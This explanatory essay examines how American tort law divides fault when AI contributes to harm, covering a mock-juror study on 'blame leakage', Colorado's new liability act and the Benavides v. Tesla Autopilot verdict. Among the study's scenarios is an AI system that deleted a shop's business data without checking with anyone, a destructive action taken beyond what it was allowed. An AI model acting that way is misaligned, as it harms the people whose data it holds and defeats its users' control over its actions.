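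*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart that the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026, lists 14 states with several liability, seven with joint and several liability and 29 with a modified form of joint and several liability. The share of fault that triggers joint liability varies, and Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, but it would recover nothing from a bankrupt restaurant owner.

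Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* gives the usual defence of joint and several liability, which is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a slightly responsible defendant who can pay. That argument is weaker when the victim is also at fault. According to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, once states began to compare fault in percentages, defendants objected that making one wrongdoer pay everyone's share was inconsistent.

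Other thresholds apply to the victim's own fault. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), also updated in June 2026, counts the states that follow each rule:

| Rule | States | Shop owner at 50% fault receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: no bar | 10 | $50,000 |
| 51% bar | 25 | Usually $50,000 |
| 50% bar | 10 | Nothing |
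| Contributory negligence: any fault is a bar | 4 and the District of Columbia | Nothing |

South Dakota alone lets a victim recover only if the victim's negligence was slight. Recent changes have mostly made it harder for victims to recover. Florida adopted a 51% bar in 2023, Louisiana adopted one in January 2026, and New York introduced a similar bar for some motor accident claims in May.

The table includes the word "usually" because in some states, such as Minnesota, a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing if several defendants share the other half, so that each is less at fault than the victim. That rule is especially hard on people harmed by AI, because a developer, a deployer and a user may all have contributed to the same harm.

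### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, all with a $100,000 loss. Besides the data loss, the cases involved a fake kidnapping call that used cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, a man who damaged his kidneys by adding a friend's fasting advice to an AI diet plan, and an unpublished novel that leaked after an editor uploaded it to an AI system.

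Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the company that built and deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. After learning how the law would turn their percentages into money, participants gave a final answer.

In the first phase, 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants did so in nearly 40% of the answers on the leaked novel and the data loss, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet plan. One participant put 65% on the AI in the data loss case because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company, which had not been directly involved.

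Blaming the AI had little to do with seeing a mind in it. The researchers asked participants how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Ratings of planning and self-control had a correlation of 0.12 with the fault participants gave the AI, and ratings of feeling had a correlation of 0.11. Either could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero.

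Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measured it in two ways, which three participants in the leaked novel case illustrate. All three began with 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI.

If the company ought to take the AI's whole share, the new division should be 10, 55 and 35. Any net increase for the victim and user is leakage. The other measure treats it as neutral to keep the three parties' fault in the same proportions. Their original shares add up to 85, so dividing each by 0.85 gives

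10 ÷ 0.85 = 11.8, 40 ÷ 0.85 = 47.1 and 35 ÷ 0.85 = 41.2.

| | Victim | Company | User | Leakage if the company should take it all | Leakage if rescaling is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | None | None |
| Participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 points | None |
| Participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 points | 17 points |

Participant C moved more than the AI's 15 percentage points, because C also cut the company's share from 40% to 30%. If everyone could pay, the victim would receive $90,000 under A's division, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

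Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed leakage on the stricter measure. The leakage went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, which excluded two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, 26 of 95 (27%) showed leakage.

The 27% figure is much more informative than the 73%, which largely reflects arithmetic. Anyone who keeps the same proportions, as B did, counts as leaking on the stricter measure unless they had put almost no fault on the victim and user to begin with. In the 69 answers that did not count as leaking on the proportional measure, the company kept roughly its original proportion of the fault or more.

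Even the 27% may not describe real juries. The participants had already blamed the AI when they learned that they could not, but a real verdict form would never have listed it. A comparison group that divided fault among three parties from the start would have shown whether the victim ends up worse off. Some participants may also have changed their minds because the researchers asked them twice. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test on the legal concepts, and they did not deliberate together.

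### Whether the company should take the AI's share

Leaving the share on the AI would be worse for the victim than any of these divisions. Some states already let jurors assign fault to someone who is not in court. *New Role for Nonparties in Tort Actions* (Benson, 1986) discusses a then-new Colorado law of this kind under the name "the empty chair". Under several liability, a jury that left 15% of the fault on an AI would in effect deduct $15,000 from the $100,000 award, because the victim could not collect that share from anyone.

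The stricter measure assumes that the deployer should bear the whole share, a view that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not fully endorse. One participant argued, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The company can also insure against the AI's errors.

The law already treats employers this way under vicarious liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer could owe the whole award. If a company could keep its AI's share separate from its own, it might escape that result by replacing the employee with software.

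But a user can also be responsible for what an AI does. The restaurant owner gave the AI a password to a shared server and did not say whose data was on it. A juror who at first blamed the AI for deleting the shop's data could reasonably decide, on reflection, that the restaurant owner should have warned it, and the stricter measure would count that decision as leakage.

The assumption fits two of the four cases, kidnapping and diet, particularly badly because the researchers wrote them so that the AI company caused none of the harm. Their figures imply that 25 of the 97 answers came from these two cases. A participant who blamed the diet AI and later moved that share of the blame to the friend who had recommended fasting arguably gave a more accurate answer the second time.

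Proportional rescaling is closer to how American courts usually divide the shortfall when a wrongdoer cannot pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised two solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. But a bankrupt defendant is usually independent of the others, while an AI system is one company's product. That is a good reason to give the company more than its proportional share when the error came from the AI's design, though not when it came from the user's instructions.

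### Whether jurors bend the facts to fit the law

A juror who knows that a victim found 50% at fault gets nothing might write 49% out of sympathy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the last phase by teaching two-thirds of the participants one rule with a threshold, while the rest learned only rules without thresholds. An on-screen calculator showed everyone how much the victim could recover and from whom.

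The researchers tested joint and several liability, contributory negligence, the 50% bar and the 51% version of joint and several liability separately. None had a statistically significant effect on the share of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim. Combined, the four tests showed an increase of 3.9 percentage points in that share (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn about it.

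The few participants who crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One cut the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, while giving almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the AI company's fault from 10% to exactly 51% by assuming that it had assured the user the manuscript would be safe, though the case did not say so.

This is reassuring about joint and several liability, where the estimated effect was only 0.6 points and most participants could have changed the outcome. It is less reassuring about contributory negligence, because only 23% of the answers in that test had put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, the range in which the researchers thought a change most likely. Participants also did not know whether the user could pay, whereas real jurors might guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company.

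Honest jurors may be a bigger problem for thresholds than scheming ones. Before judging fault, participants answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When they rated one party worse than another on these questions, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when they rated two parties the same, the shares they assigned were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. People seem to be fairly good at ranking the parties but poor at putting numbers on them, and a rule that makes $40,000 depend on one point needs reliable numbers.

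States differ on how much to tell jurors. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* requires judges to explain the effect of dividing fault between the victim and the defendants, but forbids them to explain the effect of dividing it among the defendants. A Colorado juror would therefore learn that the shop owner will recover nothing if found 50% at fault, but not that blaming a bankrupt restaurant owner could have much the same effect.

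### Joint and several liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI carelessly and together cause a single, unintended harm. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally limit each defendant's liability to its own share but make an exception for pollution by hazardous substances. The European Union's new directive on defective products also lets claimants hold two or more liable businesses jointly and severally liable.

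Participants A and C show what the proposal would achieve. Suppose again that the loss is $100,000 and the user is bankrupt.

| Division of fault (victim, company, user) | Several liability | 51% threshold | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 55, 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| C: 25, 30, 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of leakage to the victim | $25,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |

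Joint and several liability removes the loss caused by shifting blame to a user who cannot pay. The benefit is largest in states with a threshold, where that shift can take the company's share of fault below it. The proposal cannot recover the remaining $15,000, which is lost because blame shifted to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim. It also does not help if the jury finds that the company took reasonable care.

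The proposal is rather broad for a remedy to blame leakage. Under several liability, it would raise the award from $55,000 to $90,000 even for participant A, who leaked nothing. That may be desirable, but the reason for it is the user's bankruptcy, which could happen just as easily in a case about a ladder or a van. Supporters need to explain why victims of AI deserve this protection more than other victims.

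Joint liability could also hurt the wrong people. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it may burden small AI companies, but they expect the stronger incentive to prevent harm to outweigh that burden. They say less about users, who would also be jointly liable. If a start-up with 85% of the fault went bankrupt, a restaurant owner with 5% could owe the whole $90,000. Limiting the rule to companies that develop or deploy AI would keep most of its benefit, since its main purpose is to reach a defendant who can pay.

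### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes a different approach to harms from important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, when an automated system materially influences them. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, replaces a 2024 AI act that the state never implemented.

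If someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over such a decision, the court must assign developers and deployers their relative shares of fault. The act allows fault to go to the claimant only if existing law already does. A rejected job applicant is therefore less exposed to blame leakage than the shop owner, because the AI's share will normally go to the company that built the tool or the employer that used it.

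The applicant still bears the risk that one of the defendants cannot pay. The act creates no new joint and several liability and leaves in place any that existing law permits. Colorado's general rule permits very little, since it makes defendants pay for each other only if they deliberately planned the wrong together. In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), a pollution case, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that this rule applies even when nobody can separate the damage each defendant did. If a jury awarded the applicant $100,000 and put 60% of the fault on a bankrupt developer, the applicant would probably get $40,000. This is not certain, because the general rule refers to injuries "to person or property", and a court would have to decide whether losing a job opportunity is one.

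The act also protects developers whose customers misuse their tools. A developer is liable under it only if the employer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If a developer sold a tool for scheduling interviews and an employer used it to decide whom to reject, the developer would owe nothing under this section, but the employer would still be liable for its own conduct.

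Nguyen and colleagues left the division between developer and deployer to contracts, reasoning that two companies can negotiate it themselves. In these discrimination cases, however, Colorado's act generally voids any contract term that makes one company pay for the other's wrongdoing, although both can still buy insurance. This prevents a powerful software vendor from making every small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes. It also means that if the developer goes bankrupt, an applicant cannot count on the employer having promised to cover the developer's share.

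## Damages and real jury verdicts

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a distracted driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33% responsible, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla owes about $243 million unless it wins its appeal. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

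### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and went up to 62, which overrode the speed control but left the steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to find it.

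The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

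McGee admitted he had not been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

In three months of owning the car, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out of Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. On the day of the crash, he had done enough to earn one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

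### The case against Tesla

Before the trial, Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs could still argue that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and given inadequate warnings. They criticised three parts of the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road.
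- The system did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention.
- The car failed to brake or sound a warning for obstacles that it had detected.

Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, especially with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Tesla's emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. This reply answers the third criticism well but the first less well, because the plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac already sold a system that could be used only on suitable roads.

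Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The 23 strikeouts were probably the best evidence against Tesla, because a manufacturer has to guard against foreseeable carelessness and Tesla had a record of McGee's carelessness.

The marketing evidence was vivid but less closely connected to the crash. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements about the car, though he had probably watched a video of people driving Teslas hands-free. Bloom's order also describes Musk as claiming,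 two days before the crash, that Autopilot did not require driver monitoring, but in the quotation Musk expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

Tesla had also commissioned a survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of drivers in a fleet of 100,000 cars misunderstood the system, 7,000 people would be relying on it too much, though Tesla could say that 93% of those surveyed had understood it correctly.

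The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla objected that Judge Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But in October 2025, two months after the verdict, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

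### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued the two victims' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. His lawyers and those for Benavides's family had asked for only $54 million for him. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him fault. Tesla therefore owed only its own share of the compensatory damages:

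0.33 × $129,000,000 = $42,570,000.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce that sum, so the division of fault had little effect on the total Tesla owed. If the jury had assigned Tesla only 10% of the fault, the company would still have owed $212.9 million.

The division of fault would have mattered much more if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders with no share of the fault.

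Carmakers can face very large awards in cases that don't involve AI. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over the 2017 explosion of a modified Mustang.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

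In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that the verdict against Tesla punishes innovation. They say Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even though such features could save thousands of lives. This is a serious concern about the size of the award but a less convincing objection to liability, because the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit where and how people used Autopilot, not to remove it.

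Tesla has a stronger argument about punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its Supreme Court has compared the recklessness required to that for manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow state appeals court decisions on state law. The plaintiffs will have to show that their evidence against Tesla was stronger than in *Banner*, or that the Florida Supreme Court would disagree with that decision, to keep the $200 million.

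Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which gives a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to the $42.57 million of that sum that Tesla owes. They also argue that the U.S. Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages when that amount is already substantial.

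| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages only match compensatory | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | nothing | $42.57 million |
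| Tesla is not liable | nothing | nothing | nothing |

In the Chamber's example, a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation, but on Bloom's approach it could owe $3 million in punitive damages. The counterargument is that punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and another person's carelessness does not make its behaviour better. However, the Florida Supreme Court used the reduced compensation figure when it assessed a punitive award in a 2023 tobacco case, which favours Tesla.

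### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said her Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street and the airbag had broken her jaw. The jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

The second trial concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway at about 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

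Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. That probably helped the plaintiffs, but it cannot fully explain why they won, because Lee's two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were also plaintiffs and lost.

The legal theories and the evidence were different too. Lee's passengers had to persuade the jury that something was wrong with that particular car, whereas the *Benavides* plaintiffs could accept that the car had worked as Tesla intended and challenge its design. Nobody disputed that Autopilot was at least partly on when McGee approached the junction. The jury also heard about the strikeouts and a 2017 recommendation from federal crash investigators, to which Tesla never responded, that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

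### Verdicts on social media design

The chatbot cases have not yet provided a similar test, because Character.AI settled *Garcia* before a jury could hear it. The closest verdicts on harmful software design concern social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a child safety case.

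These verdicts show that jurors are willing to blame a company for features such as endless scrolling, even when the user chose to keep scrolling. They are weak evidence of how jurors judge machine error, because the apps worked as their designers intended and no person does the same job to compare them with.

### Higher standards for companies

When a machine replaces a driver, the main defendant often changes from a person to a company. Valerie Hans and David Ermann tested the effect of that change in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989). Participants read about workers who became ill after toxic exposure on a job. In one version "Mr. Jones" had hired the workers, and in the other "the Jones Corporation" had, but the conduct was the same. People judged the corporation to be more reckless and made it pay more.

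Hans concluded that people treat companies more harshly than individuals because they expect more of companies, given companies' greater knowledge and resources. Hans and Ermann found that the popular explanation, that jurors take money from whoever has "deep pockets", did not adequately account for the difference. In later experiments by Robert MacCoun, people treated companies more harshly than they treated wealthy individuals, but treated wealthy and poor individuals much the same. The jurors Hans interviewed for her book *Business on Trial* (2000) were often suspicious of plaintiffs too, so they were not eager to give them a company's money.

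A higher standard is partly justified because Tesla could study thousands of drivers before deciding how Autopilot should respond to an inattentive one. That reason does not explain why the judges awarded larger damages against the driverless taxi, since the defendant was a company in both versions.

### Punishing companies for counting the cost

Engineers often calculate what a precaution would cost and record the answer, which careless drivers rarely do. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi had mock jurors read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer design. Jurors gave no credit to companies that had compared the cost of the design with the value of the lives it would save, and tended to award larger punitive damages against them. Awards could be larger still when the company had placed a higher value on each life, perhaps because jurors thought the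 punishment had to exceed the company's figure.

Suppose a safer design costs $60 million and would prevent five deaths. If the company values each life at $10 million, the benefit is

5 × $10,000,000 = $50,000,000,

so under the Hand formula, leaving the design unchanged is not negligent. At $3 million per life the benefit is only $15 million, and the company makes the same decision. Viscusi's results suggest that the company using the more generous figure could receive the larger punishment, and that a company with no written analysis might do better than either.

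General Motors experienced something like this. In 1973, one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, estimated what deaths in fuel fires cost the company per vehicle, assuming 500 deaths a year, $200,000 per death and 41 million vehicles:

500 × $200,000 ÷ 41,000,000 = $2.44.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge reduced the sum to about $1.1 billion.

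Jurors can be rational in holding a memo like this against a company. It shows that the company knew people would die, and knowledge of a danger is a proper reason for punitive damages. But when jurors punish a company for making the comparison at all, they encourage other companies to avoid studying risks or to keep the results out of writing.

AI developers are especially exposed because they have to choose many of these trade-offs as numbers. For example, a car that brakes for more objects beside the road will also brake more often for things that are not there, and a car behind may hit it. An engineer has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each crash avoided. Human drivers make a similar trade-off without writing it down, but the engineer's decision leaves a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury.

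The records in *Benavides* were different, because they mainly concerned warnings Tesla had received and misuse it had logged. Hindsight bias may also have affected the jury. The Chamber cites later work by Viscusi on this bias, which makes it difficult for jurors to judge a decision as it looked before the accident. A jury in 2025 might easily have thought a safeguard was obvious because newer cars had it, although Florida law required it to judge the car by the technology of 2019.

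### The cases that juries never see

According to Fortune, lawsuits against Tesla over crashes seldom reach a jury because judges often dismiss them or Tesla settles. In April 2024, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in an Autopilot crash, as the trial was about to begin. Uber also settled with relatives of the pedestrian its self-driving test car killed in Arizona, and Cruise settled with a woman whom one of its robotaxis had dragged along a San Francisco street.

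In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides usually settle if they agree on who would win, so the cases that reach trial tend to be the uncertain ones rather than a random sample. If jurors became much more hostile to machines, defendants would pay more to settle and take only their stronger cases to trial, so the share of trials they won might hardly change.

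Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, as noted in Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. That looks like an expensive mistake now. But if Tesla had known that losing would cost $242.57 million, refusing would still have made financial sense, ignoring legal fees, as long as it put its chance of losing below

$60 million ÷ $242.57 million = 25%.

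That estimate was plausible, since Tesla had already won twice in California. A slightly more cautious company would have settled, and the best-known verdict about Autopilot would not exist.

No jury has decided the same case with a person in the machine's place. McGee and Autopilot had different jobs and made different mistakes in the same crash, so the 67–33 split does not compare human and machine error. A closer match would be a driving instructor with a second brake pedal who saw the stop sign, the Tahoe and the pedestrian, and did nothing. A jury might well have put more than 33% of the fault on that instructor, but it would have been very unlikely to add $200 million in punitive damages.
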